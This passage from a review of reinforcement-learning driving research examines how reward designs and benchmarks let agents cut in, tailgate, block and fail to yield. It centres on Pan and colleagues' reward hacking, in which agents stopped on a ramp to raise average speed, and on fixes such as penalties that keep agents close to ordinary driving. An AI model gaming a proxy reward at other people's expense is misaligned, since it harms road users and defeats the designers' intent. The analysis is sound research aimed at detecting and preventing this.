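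Comfort works in a similar way. The simulator checks six measures of the ego vehicle's acceleration, jerk and turning, none of which covers the comfort of people in other vehicles. Exceeding the limit on one measure cuts the reward by a twelfth, and exceeding all six cuts it by half. In CARLA the limits are loose enough to allow braking at up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. Jaeger and colleagues say that they had no human reference data for CARLA's simulated cars and that CaRL's driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

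The nuPlan limits are stricter and come from human driving. With replayed traffic, CaRL scored 89 out of 100 for comfort, compared with 95 for a rule-based planner and 99 for the recorded human drivers. The team then trained another version with separate points for comfort, time to collision and keeping to the speed limit. This version scored 97 for comfort and 93.9 overall, up from 91.3 overall for the first version. It also had twice as much training, so some of the improvement may not be due to the new reward.

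This seems to count against using a single main term, but also giving points for comfort, obeying the speed limit and avoiding near-collisions did worse in preliminary CARLA tests. A stationary car rarely fails on any of these, so the agent could collect the points without driving. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene already moving at the human driver's speed, which makes it harder for the agent to fall into staying still.

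The nuPlan work also gives some direct evidence that rewarding progress can lead to aggressive driving. An agent can finish its route before the 15 seconds are up, and then has no more progress to earn and little to lose by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents trained this way drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. They fixed this by adding a constant bonus for every moment the agent survived, which made up 60% of the available reward. They do not report how often the aggressive driving occurred, or how hard it made other vehicles brake.

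## What have trained agents done to the vehicles around them?

Few researchers have measured how a trained agent affects the drivers around it. Most report how often the agent crashes and how fast it goes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), for example, surrounds its agent with aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. The measures it defines include the share of episodes without a collision, the agent's average speed and how quickly it learns. None of these would change if the agent regularly forced the car behind it to brake hard.

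Poots (2024) had trouble comparing the results of *RACE-SM*, a study of merging onto a motorway, with earlier work because other researchers rarely report the effect on surrounding vehicles. One exception is *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), which evaluates lane changes by the time headway to vehicles behind as well as ahead, a measure that would register a tight cut-in. But the evidence on rough driving comes mostly from a few small experiments, some recordings that researchers watched, and inferences from the reward.

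### Cutting in

Poots measured the effect on other drivers more directly than most studies. In the traffic simulator SUMO, the agents had to merge from an on-ramp onto a two-lane motorway. Each agent entered the ramp at 13 m/s and had to find a gap among cars travelling at about 26 m/s, which were controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In the tests, a quarter of the drivers in the lane nearer the ramp were uncooperative.

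One agent had a selfish reward. It gained points for speed, lost points for going faster than the car it pulled in behind, and lost 20 points for crashing. Another agent's reward gave equal weight to the drivers directly ahead and behind. Poots assumed that these drivers want the agent to choose a large gap, stay near the middle of it and go at least as fast as the car behind.

| Result over 100 merges | Selfish reward | Equal weight |
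|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 |
| Merges in which someone braked hard | 9 | 2 |
| Merges with under 10 s to collision with the car behind | 5 | 0 |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s |

The differences all favour the considerate agent, but the numbers are small. If the two agents were equally rough, a gap as wide as 9 to 2 would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. The count of hard braking also includes the agent's own braking as well as the braking it induced in other vehicles. The 10-second threshold is lenient, since a car closing at 4.6 m/s from 45 m back would fall below it.

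Merging roughly did not make the selfish agent faster. Most of its near-misses happened when it pulled out from a bad position in front of faster cars. The considerate agent merged faster and never crashed, so it would probably have scored higher on the selfish reward too. That suggests, by Ng's test, that the selfish agent had not found the best policy for its own reward.

Discounting may be part of the reason. Judging by the size of the training scores, an agent receives its reward once, when it merges, and each second of delay reduces the value of that reward by about 10%. Accelerating from 21.4 to 24.1 m/s at the maximum rate takes 0.9 seconds and raises the reward for speed by 13%, but the delay reduces its value by about 9%. The selfish agent therefore had little to gain by waiting to merge until it matched the traffic's speed, and its reward had no term for the driver who had to slow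 down.

Sisask and colleagues tested their Tartu agents in Waymax, with IDM controlling the other cars' speeds, and examined 56 failed runs. In 11% of these, or about six, the agent moved into the lane of another vehicle, which didn't slow down in time and hit it from the side or from behind. If the other vehicle braked in time, the run did not count as a failure, so these cases don't show how often the agents forced others to brake.

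One of the Tartu agents also made some lane changes very late. Sisask and colleagues placed it in the wrong lane for a turn in 128 test scenes. Before right turns it usually changed lanes almost at once, but before left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. On a busy road, a change that late could easily force another driver to brake. The test checked only whether the agent turned from the correct lane, which it did in all but one scene.

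*Cooperative Lane Changing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that rewarding a car for keeping its own delay short often makes it compete selfishly for lanes. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025), however, reports that agents that pursued their own speed benefited traffic as a whole. Their reward also penalized every lane change, which may have helped, since agents that change lanes less cut in on fewer people.

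### A planner that counts on people braking

In the best-known example of a car that cuts in to make a human slow down, the car was controlled by a planner, a program that searches for the car's best next moves, rather than a trained driving policy. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) described the planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They gave it a model of a human driver built with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain someone's behavior.

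The planner chooses the car's actions u to maximise

R(u, h(u))

where R is the car's own reward and h(u) is the model's prediction of how the human will respond to u. If the model predicts that the human will brake when the car pulls in, the planner can include that braking in its plan.

In simulation, a car controlled by a planner merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and reversed slightly at a junction to make another driver go first. A user study suggested that real people responded roughly as planned. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merged behind the human when the planner treated them as a moving obstacle. It merged ahead when the planner used a model of the human's behavior, which predicted that they would brake.

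The researchers present this as coordination, with some justification. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of the work, points out that a car changing lanes normally makes others slow down by nudging its way in. The 2018 journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found that planning around human responses was more efficient than treating people as obstacles. Whether such planning is also considerate depends on how hard the human has to brake and how much weight the car's reward gives to that braking.

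Most trained driving agents have no explicit model of human drivers. They could still come to rely on other drivers' braking, which the highway-env reward allows, but this is an inference. Sadigh and colleagues showed that a planner can exploit other people's braking, but did not show that trained agents learn to do so.

### Tailgating

Jiang, Croft and Burke trained agents in highway-env and recorded how close they drove to the car ahead (*Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2024; final version 2026). The other cars used the car-following model IDM and the lane-changing rule MOBIL.

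The base reward was not a progress reward. An agent could earn up to 0.4 points for matching the speed of the surrounding traffic and up to 0.1 for keeping right, and it lost 1 point for a collision. Jiang and colleagues then added a bonus for influence:

bonus = [H(action, given the agent's own state) − H(action, given its own state and the other cars)] / log(number of actions)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The bonus is high when an observer would find the agent's next action hard to predict without seeing the other cars but easy to predict after seeing them. It is zero if the agent drives the same way whatever the others do. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the bonus by a weight between −10 and 10, in steps of two, and trained 30 agents at each weight.

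Agents with positive bonus weights kept shorter gaps, drove faster and crashed more. The gaps are in metres, but a shorter gap at a higher speed also means a shorter time headway. The bonus clearly caused this behaviour, because agents with weights above about 2 scored worse on the base reward, and only the bonus made up for the points they lost by driving closer and faster than the traffic. The experiment is good evidence that a reward term can produce close following, but it does not test a reward for speed.

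Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agent may speed up behind other cars to make them change lanes. This seems unlikely to work with highway-env's default settings, because the scripted cars have a politeness factor of zero, which means the car behind them doesn't affect whether they move over.

A simpler explanation is that driving close to another car earns the bonus by itself, because an agent right behind a car has to choose its actions according to what that car does. Jiang and colleagues found that the influence measure rose as gaps shrank, and that it rose more for agents with positive weights.

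The researchers did not measure whether other cars braked or changed lanes in response. The average gap is also an imperfect measure of tailgating, because a car that drives faster than the traffic keeps catching up with other cars, even if it never follows any of them closely for long.

Rachum and colleagues propose a more specific measure, which is the average probability that the agent does anything other than slow down across a set of situations in which a car is close ahead. This would be easy to calculate for a trained agent because it requires no further driving. One drawback is that it would also penalise an agent for holding its speed when the gap was already opening.

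The Tartu agents may also have followed too closely. In 14% of the 56 failed Waymax runs, a vehicle ahead or to the side braked and the agent hit it. Short headways would cause crashes like these, but so would slow reactions, and Sisask and colleagues do not report headways.

Racing provides a cleaner test of how the reward affects aggression, though not on public roads. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) compared racing agents trained on an aggressive reward, which gave overtaking a high weight, with agents trained on a timid one, which had a collision penalty almost five times the default. The aggressive agents attempted far more overtakes and finished in better positions, but also had significantly more collisions and spent much more time off the track. Overtaking is the point of a race, so their driving can't be judged by motorway standards, but changing the reward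 measurably increased collisions.

### Blocking

In *PredictionNet*, Kamenev, Wang and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained an agent to speed up and close a gap before someone else can move into it, as drivers sometimes do.

NVIDIA's PredictionNet is a neural network trained on recorded driving to predict how all the vehicles in a scene will move. Kamenev and colleagues used it in a simulator to control the cars around a reinforcement learning agent. Each scene had three cars: the agent's car, a car ahead of it, and a neighbour that cut in when there was a gap between them. The agent controlled only its own acceleration.

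The basic reward was for following the car ahead smoothly. It depended on the distance to that car and on changes in the agent's speed and acceleration. If the neighbouring car cut in, the agent lost 1 point and the episode ended. In a separate task, the agent received the same penalty for colliding after the car ahead braked suddenly.

| Failures in the test | Cruise control | Imitating human drivers | Reinforcement learning |
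|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour cut in | 88% | 56% | 2% |
| Car ahead braked harshly | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The trained agent learned to speed up and block the neighbouring vehicle from moving in. The version that imitated human drivers let the vehicle in more than half the time, so the trained agent blocked far more often than the human driving in the data would suggest. The percentages are rough. Kamenev and colleagues describe ten test runs per policy, and a 2% failure rate is possible only if each run included several attempts.

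In this test, the agent fails if a neighbouring driver cuts in front of it. Kamenev and colleagues describe these cut-ins as aggressive, and some drivers might want their car to resist them. But the agent would receive the same penalty for letting in a driver whose lane was about to end. Kamenev and colleagues measured how often the agent blocked the neighbouring driver, but not whether that driver then had to brake or swerve.

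The results on harsh braking show that the method does not always produce pushy driving. The agent penalized for collisions learned to slow down and leave more room. Neither agent drove a real car. The team tested PredictionNet over about 530 km of real roads, but without the part trained by reinforcement learning.

A progress reward could also encourage blocking, because letting a slower car in slows the agent down. This is an inference from the reward, and the PredictionNet experiment does not test it. Agents can also delay people on a larger scale, as when Pan and colleagues' agents blocked an on-ramp to keep motorway traffic moving.

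Sometimes an agent blocks the road without gaining anything. Sisask and colleagues found that their agents got stuck in 17% of their CARLA test scenarios. In some cases the agent pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming the other way. Both stopped before colliding and stayed there. A human in the oncoming vehicle might have backed up or squeezed past, but CARLA's scripted driver waited. In other cases the agent stopped halfway round a tight turn even though it had room to finish. The researchers suspect that it had not met turns like these in training.

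### Failing to yield

Sisask and colleagues give the fullest account of how trained agents treat other people at junctions. They studied one of their two agents most closely, watching recordings of its mistakes and building test scenes to see which traffic rules it followed.

The agent earned 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached, and waypoints were about five seconds apart at the speed limit. For the tests, the researchers set every penalty to the highest level used in training. At that level, the agent lost 2 points for a collision at 10 m/s, as many as it earned for reaching eight waypoints. In training, such a collision would also end the drive. The agent lost 0.01 points for each tenth of a second it spent accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 m/s². The remaining terms covered leaving the road, crossing a red light line, keeping to the lane and staying in motion.

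The team deliberately did not penalize the agent for driving past a stop sign or for making another road user give way. Their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are far more common in Tartu, so they did not want the agent to stop at every line. They also had not found a general way to calculate whether a vehicle had yielded.

In CARLA, the agent often broke the rule at stop signs. The researchers watched 117 violations:

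- In 62%, there was nobody at the junction or nobody the agent needed to give way to.
- In 24%, the agent did give way, but it stopped before or after the sign.
- In 14%, or about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

A simple count of stop-sign violations would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to others, and it would not separate the 16 dangerous cases from the many harmless ones. People judged which cases were dangerous by watching recordings. They did not measure time to collision or how hard the other vehicles braked.

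The red-light violations are also hard to judge. In about 18 of the 110, the agent drove round the line through the oncoming lane, where it could meet a vehicle leaving the junction head-on. Sisask and colleagues do not report how often another vehicle was there.

They also identified the causes of all 15 collisions between this agent and other vehicles in CARLA:

| Cause | Collisions |
|---|---|
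| Side-swipe | 5 |
| Agent was in the oncoming lane to pass another vehicle | 3 |
| Another vehicle ran into the back of the agent | 3 |
| Agent did not yield at a four-way stop | 2 |
| Another vehicle drove into the oncoming lane | 1 |
| Vehicles were already touching when the scene began | 1 |

At least five of these, the failures to yield and the collisions in the oncoming lane, came from the agent taking space that another driver needed. It is harder to tell who caused the side-swipes and rear-end collisions. A car can be hit from behind because it cut in or braked suddenly, or because the other driver made a mistake.

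To test whether the agent had learned priority rules, the researchers built 63 scenes in which a vehicle on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The agent drove both vehicles. There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, close to the 50% expected by chance, even though the other vehicle had the stop line. Hiding the stop lines changed the result in only one scene.

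The two copies had evidently learned to avoid each other without the rule human drivers rely on. This works when the same policy drives both cars, but a human on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait, and might not brake in time if it pulled out. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their agents depend too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles.

The agent stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenes. In a second version of the same scenes, where the pedestrian walked across without reacting to the car, the agent stopped in 14%, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%.

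The researchers count passing behind a pedestrian as yielding, which gives a success rate of 85%. A pedestrian might not consider it yielding if the car passed close behind at speed, and the researchers do not report the distance. The pedestrians in training also followed fixed paths, so the agent never encountered one there who hesitated, stepped back or stopped in fright.

The most direct measurement of harm to others in this work comes from training. Each driver's collision penalty was drawn at random between 0 and 1. Drivers with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. Drivers with a high penalty were not much safer than others when paired with a low-penalty driver. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver can do only so much to avoid a collision without effort from the other.

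These figures cover only collisions, so they leave out the times a careful driver avoided one by braking or swerving. Other self-play agents have also driven aggressively through gaps in traffic, which a collision count would leave out unless someone misjudged the gap and crashed.

### Harsh braking and timid driving

An agent can also endanger the driver behind by braking too hard or too often. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained both the merging cars and the traffic they were joining. In one run, after about 7 million episodes, both groups settled on braking at the 5 m/s² limit in every situation. At that rate, a car travelling at 25 m/s would stop in five seconds, which on a real motorway would create an emergency for anyone behind it.

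This looks like a failure of training, since a policy that ignores its surroundings is unlikely to be optimal under any sensible reward. The result is direct evidence of how the cars braked, but the danger to a human driver behind them is an inference.

A similar problem has occurred on real roads, where a robotaxi fleet braked unnecessarily hard near cyclists. This raised the risk of rear-end collisions and drew the attention of US safety regulators. Rachum and colleagues cite the case as an example of unwanted behaviour in an automated system, but do not link it to a progress reward.

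Timid driving can leave more room for others, but it does not always make an agent safer. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a negative influence bonus took points from an agent whenever its driving depended on what other vehicles did. Agents trained with this bonus drove more slowly and kept larger gaps, but when the bonus's weight fell below −4, they crashed more often and spent less time in the right-hand lane. The researchers think the lost points had taught these agents to ignore the vehicles around them.

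## How can a reward for fast traffic leave some drivers stuck?

Most of the reward functions described so far reward the ego vehicle for its own progress. A designer who cares about other drivers might instead reward everyone's progress, measured as the average speed of all the vehicles on the road. Pan and colleagues tried this at a motorway merge, and some of their agents learned to stop on the on-ramp and stay there.

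### The merging experiment

In the experiment, which ran in Flow, cars on a ramp try to join a straight stretch of motorway that carries far more traffic. IDM drives most of the cars, and a trained policy sets the acceleration of the others. The policy observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind, so unlike the standard highway-env agent, it can detect the first driver waiting behind each car it controls.

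Pan and colleagues defined a "true" reward to represent the designers' goals of short average commutes and little acceleration. They then trained agents on a proxy reward that replaced average commute time with average speed. Faster traffic usually means shorter trips, so the substitution looks harmless.

Policies with small neural networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Motorway drivers no longer had to slow down to let anyone in, and because they greatly outnumbered the drivers on the ramp, the average speed rose. The average commute got longer because the people in the stopped cars were stuck. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents in the same environment and point out in *Correlated Proxies* that a stopped car also traps everyone behind it on the ramp.

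### How the two averages come apart

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Twenty cars each have 1.2 km to drive, 18 of them on the motorway and two on the ramp. In one case, the ramp cars merge and everyone slows down a little. In the other, the ramp cars stop and are still there after ten minutes.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| 18 motorway cars | 24 m/s, 50 s | 30 m/s, 40 s |
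| 2 ramp cars | 15 m/s, 80 s | 0 m/s, 600 s so far |
| Average speed with all 20 on the road | 23.1 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Average travel time of the 20 | 53 s | 96 s so far |

A stopped car lowers the sum of all cars' speeds by at most the speed it would otherwise have had, here 15 m/s, even if it waits indefinitely. With these speeds, stopping the ramp cars raises the average speed as long as they make up fewer than about 29% of all cars.

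Rewarding short travel times would not always solve the problem, because enough fast drivers can keep the average low even when others are stuck. If new cars kept the motorway equally full, about 270 would pass in the ten minutes. The average travel time, including the two stuck cars, would be about 44 seconds, which is shorter than in the merging case. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, however, the average commute did get worse.

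### Four faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested four faulty traffic rewards, one of which replaced commute time with speed. For each reward, they trained policy networks of different sizes and checked whether the true reward was lower for larger networks.

| Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
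| Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The last fault lets an agent delay cars outside the measured area without being penalized. Pan and colleagues compare it to a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar real case, congestion on suburban roads in Los Gatos, California, and traces it partly to routing algorithms that send drivers down a shortcut that lacks room for them.

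Nobody could have told from the formulas alone that too small a penalty would matter for lane changes but not for acceleration.

### Do more capable agents block more?

Pan and colleagues use network size as a rough measure of capability. Across their traffic, pandemic, medical and Atari tasks, they varied the number of parameters by factors of 100 to 10,000. In the merging task, smaller networks merged and larger ones blocked, with an abrupt change at a certain size that they call a phase transition. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of the blocking.

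The researchers also varied how finely the traffic agents could control their cars, by rounding each acceleration to a multiple of a fixed step. With finer steps, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. This is weaker support for the idea that more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more, because the agents with finer control were no better at earning the proxy reward. They seem to have earned about the same amount in a different way that happened to be worse for people on the road.

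It is also unclear why the small networks merged. Always braking is a very simple policy, so even a tiny network could represent it. Size probably affected which solution the training found rather than which solutions were possible. If so, the switch from merging to braking could happen at a different network size with another learning algorithm or a longer training run. Pan and colleagues varied training time in the Atari game but not in traffic.

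Blocking was not the usual outcome either. For a separate test, one of the researchers labelled the policies rewarded for average speed as acceptable or problematic, based on their true reward, and left out the ambiguous ones. Seven of the remaining 23 were problematic. The test measured how well a program could pick these out by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, a network with one hidden layer of four units. Three versions of the program rated a problematic policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

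These experiments show that an agent can score higher in training while treating some drivers worse, and that a pilot study with a small network can miss this. They cover only simple road layouts, traffic controlled by formulas, and a limited range of network sizes, so they don't show at what network size, if any, an agent driving through a town from camera images would start to do the same.

### Keeping the agent close to ordinary driving

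Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this idea. They start with a base policy, here an ordinary way of driving, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

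In the merging task, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes under the base policy, a network trained to imitate IDM. Pan and colleagues found the opposite relationship in the same task, but they compared whole runs driven by agents trained on the proxy. The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on who is driving. Drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so ordinary traffic contains almost no examples of high average speeds with long commutes.

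The remedy is to penalise the agent for ending up in situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues train it to maximise

proxy return − λ × √χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. To calculate it, take each situation and action the agent gets into, divide how often it comes up for the agent by how often it comes up for the base policy, average these ratios over the agent's driving and subtract 1. A car that sits on a ramp a thousand times as often as ordinary drivers do pushes the average up very quickly.

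The theory sets the penalty weight λ at σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. At a correlation of 0.3, λ is about 95% of its value at zero correlation, and at 0.9 it is about 44%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy return improves by more than the penalty, the true return must improve too, but they cannot guarantee that such an improvement exists.

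They trained five policies for each method and report the median true reward. Values closer to zero are better.

| Merging policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy (imitates IDM) | −2.28 |
| Penalty on unusual actions only | −1.29 |
| Penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The best penalty turned a disastrous policy into one that beat the base policy and closed more than 80% of the gap to training on the true reward. Penalising only unusual actions worked nearly as well in the traffic task, but did little or nothing in the pandemic and medical tasks.

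Laidlaw and colleagues chose their training settings partly to make sure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, so the first row does not show how often it would happen by accident. They also report each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A designer would not normally have that reward and might not match these results.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the penalised policy still sometimes got into situations the base policy never reached. The penalty relies on a second neural network to estimate the ratios, and this network hadn't been trained enough to flag every such situation. Training the network more thoroughly made these situations much rarer.

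Another approach is to correct the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method in which a judge compares pairs of drives, one by the agent and one by a reference policy. The method learns a correction to the reward from the judge's choices. Agents trained on the corrected reward beat the reference policy. In the other tasks, the method also beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin, but in traffic it did not beat all of them by such a margin. The judge was a program that applied the true reward with some random error. A human judge would have to notice the stuck cars, which should be easy if the recording shows the ramp.

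Designers can also account for the ramp separately in the reward. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria*, a 2025 survey, describes a merging reward that combines average speed with a penalty for the length of the queue on the ramp. *Z-Merge* (2025) also penalises queues, and adds a penalty to stop cars from standing still at the end of the merging lane. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) averages speeds on the motorway and in the merging lane separately. In the invented example, giving those two averages equal weight would make merging score higher, at 39 against 30.

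### What Flow's usual reward adds

Researchers who use Flow for merging often train on more than average speed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, give a typical version:

reward = speed term + 0.1 × headway term + acceleration term

A collision makes the reward zero. The speed term is 1 when every vehicle travels at a target speed and falls as vehicles deviate from it. Each vehicle's deviation is squared before averaging, so one stopped car lowers the score more than several slightly slow ones. In the invented example, with a target of 30 m/s, merging scores 0.75 and stopping scores 0.68, even though stopping gives a higher average speed. With only one car on the ramp instead of two, both choices would score about 0.78.

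The headway term penalises tailgating by any controlled car that is moving with a time headway of less than one second. At 0.6 seconds the penalty is 0.04 points per step, which equals the drop in the speed term if every vehicle slowed from the target speed to 4% below it. The penalty is small, but it should discourage tailgating because one car closing up on the car ahead adds very little to the speed of the whole network.

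But the headway penalty applies only to the gap ahead of a controlled car. If that car cuts in and leaves an IDM driver 0.6 seconds behind it, the reward does not penalize the short gap. The driver's braking changes the reward only slightly, through the speed term.

The headway term doesn't help drivers stuck on the ramp either, because a stopped car is exempt. The acceleration term may make things worse for them. It penalizes the controlled cars when their average acceleration or braking exceeds 0.1, presumably in m/s². If there is only one controlled car, it loses 0.9 points for each step it accelerates at 1 m/s² to merge, but none while stopped.

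In Liu and colleagues' version of the merging task, the proxy reward combines speed, acceleration and headway, weighted 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward replaces speed with commute time and keeps the same weights. If the earlier experiments also used these weights, their agents learned to block the ramp even though the headway term penalized tailgating.

### Rewards built from written descriptions

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill wanted to know whether a program could build such a reward from a plain description of good driving. In their method, a dialogue between two language models produces a short, agreed list of things to measure. The program then invents pairs of outcomes, uses a language model to pick the one in each pair that better fits the description, and calculates the weights from those choices. The whole process works without running the traffic simulator.

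Under one of their descriptions, cars should keep traffic smooth, leave safe gaps and avoid tailgating. The researchers had a language model write it from a summary of the three-part reward, to imitate what a careful person might write. They then ranked 500 simulated drives by the new reward and by the original, and scored the agreement between the two rankings from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with 0 meaning no relation.

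The new reward scored −0.03, so its ranking was essentially unrelated to the original's. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. A far more detailed description that spelled out the trade-offs between the terms raised the method's score only to 0.20. These scores are averages over three runs and cover the whole reward, so they do not measure how well it handled tailgating specifically. The researchers did not train driving agents on the new rewards. Still, naming tailgating in the description was not enough to recover the original reward.

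The method scored much higher, 0.95, when the original reward was just the average speed of all vehicles. Here that average served as the standard of good driving, although it had led Pan and colleagues' agents to block the ramp. It has no term for how long any one car waits. The matching description includes a warning against leaving cars stuck, but it also allows one car to "wait a moment on the ramp" to prevent a jam on the motorway.

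## Why do common simulators and scores miss harm to other road users?

Pan and colleagues noticed the blocked ramp because they calculated commute times as well as average speed. Tests of a single driving agent rarely include a second measure like that. Most count crashes, traffic violations and distance covered. The simulated drivers around the agent either can't react to it or react faster than a person could. An agent can therefore pass while driving in a way that would frighten or endanger real people.

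### Traffic that cannot react

In the cut-in example above, the ego vehicle pulls in at 22 m/s, 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. In log replay that car cannot brake, so it reaches the ego vehicle after five seconds.

The result then depends on how long the simulation runs. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings, simulates four seconds. At that point the cars are still 3 m apart, so the test records no collision. nuPlan itself runs for 15 seconds, long enough for the follower to hit the ego vehicle from behind. On a real road the follower would most likely have braked. Neither test can measure this induced braking, because log replay gives the follower its recorded deceleration whatever the ego vehicle does.

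### Traffic that always brakes in time

IDM followers have the opposite defect: they respond instantly and never look away.

Suppose the ego vehicle pulls in more slowly, at 15 m/s, again 15 m ahead of a car doing 25 m/s. A follower that starts braking at once has to slow at 3.3 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is firm but manageable. A person who takes one second to react loses 10 m of the gap and then has to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can do. An IDM follower avoids contact, so the cut-in counts as a success, even though it could easily end in a crash with a human follower.

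CARLA's scripted cars also brake for the agent. An agent that turns left across an oncoming car may complete the turn only because that car stops, and no collision will be recorded.

### Collisions that don't count

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, explain that because the other road users in NAVSIM don't react, the score penalises only at-fault collisions. The ego vehicle is at fault if:

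- it hits something stationary;
- it hits anything with its front;
- its side is involved in a collision while it is in a junction or in more than one lane.

If the ego vehicle mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard though the road ahead is clear, and the car behind runs into it, none of the three conditions applies, so the agent isn't penalized for the collision. The rules do penalize some bad cut-ins. The ego vehicle is at fault if the car behind hits its side while it is still straddling two lanes, but not if that car hits its rear a moment later, once the lane change is complete.

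The exemption makes sense in log replay, where it would be unfair to blame an agent for being hit by a car that cannot brake. It is harder to justify in reactive traffic, because a follower that was able to brake and still hit the ego vehicle may well have had too little room. Yet nuPlan uses the same three conditions in both kinds of traffic, according to *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023).

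The rules can also wrongly count an agent as at fault. nuPlan includes only the objects that the recording car's sensors detected, so if the agent takes a different path, a vehicle can suddenly appear right in front of it.

The exemption can remove a large share of collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested self-play agents in 200 difficult scenes with replayed traffic. The agents collided in 8.7% of runs but were at fault in only 4.9%. Some of the excused collisions were surely unavoidable, but the percentages don't show how many followed a cut-in.

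### What CARLA's score counts

CARLA's public leaderboard ranks agents by a driving score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current version, gives it as

driving score = route completion / (1 + sum of penalties)

where route completion is a percentage. Hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to the penalties, hitting another vehicle 0.7 and hitting a fixed object 0.6. Running a red light adds 0.4, as does failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and running a stop sign adds 0.25.

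An agent that finishes its route scores 59 if it hits one vehicle and 42 if it hits two, but 100 if it forces ten drivers to brake hard without hitting any of them. The scoring rules don't account for near-misses, induced braking or anyone's comfort, and the only road users they name in a yielding penalty are emergency vehicles. They list no exemption for collisions that the other driver caused.

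They do penalise an agent for driving more slowly than nearby traffic. The penalty is up to 0.4 and applies each time the agent completes a quarter of the route. Four full penalties would reduce the score to 38, which is lower than the score for finishing after two collisions. The penalty protects drivers stuck behind a very slow agent, but it could also discourage an agent from slowing down to let other drivers in.

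Until March 2025, the leaderboard's penalties built up exponentially, and CARLA reports that entrants had learned to stop partway along the route because driving on risked losing more points than it gained. On a real road, a car that did this would block the traffic behind it. Under the new formula, an agent that hits one vehicle in each quarter of the route scores 15 if it stops after the first quarter and 26 if it finishes. However, each further collision now removes a smaller share of the score than the one before.

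### What nuPlan and NAVSIM count

These two benchmarks measure more. The first version of NAVSIM's score is

score = C × D × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

C is 1 if there is no at-fault collision, 0.5 if there is one with an object such as a traffic cone, and 0 for any other at-fault collision. D is 1 if the vehicle stays in the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. The terms in brackets also range from 0 to 1.

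The simulator projects the ego vehicle forward at constant speed and awards the full time-to-collision points only if the vehicle always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision. Otherwise it awards none. A near-miss therefore loses the agent five-twelfths of the score, as much as making no progress, which gives it good reason to protect the people in front of it. But the test excludes vehicles behind, so after the ego vehicle cuts in, a follower could be half a second from hitting it without affecting this term.

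nuPlan's version, with a threshold of 0.95 seconds, ignores vehicles behind as well. It also misses tailgating at matched speeds: an ego vehicle 5 m behind another car passes if both are doing 25 m/s.

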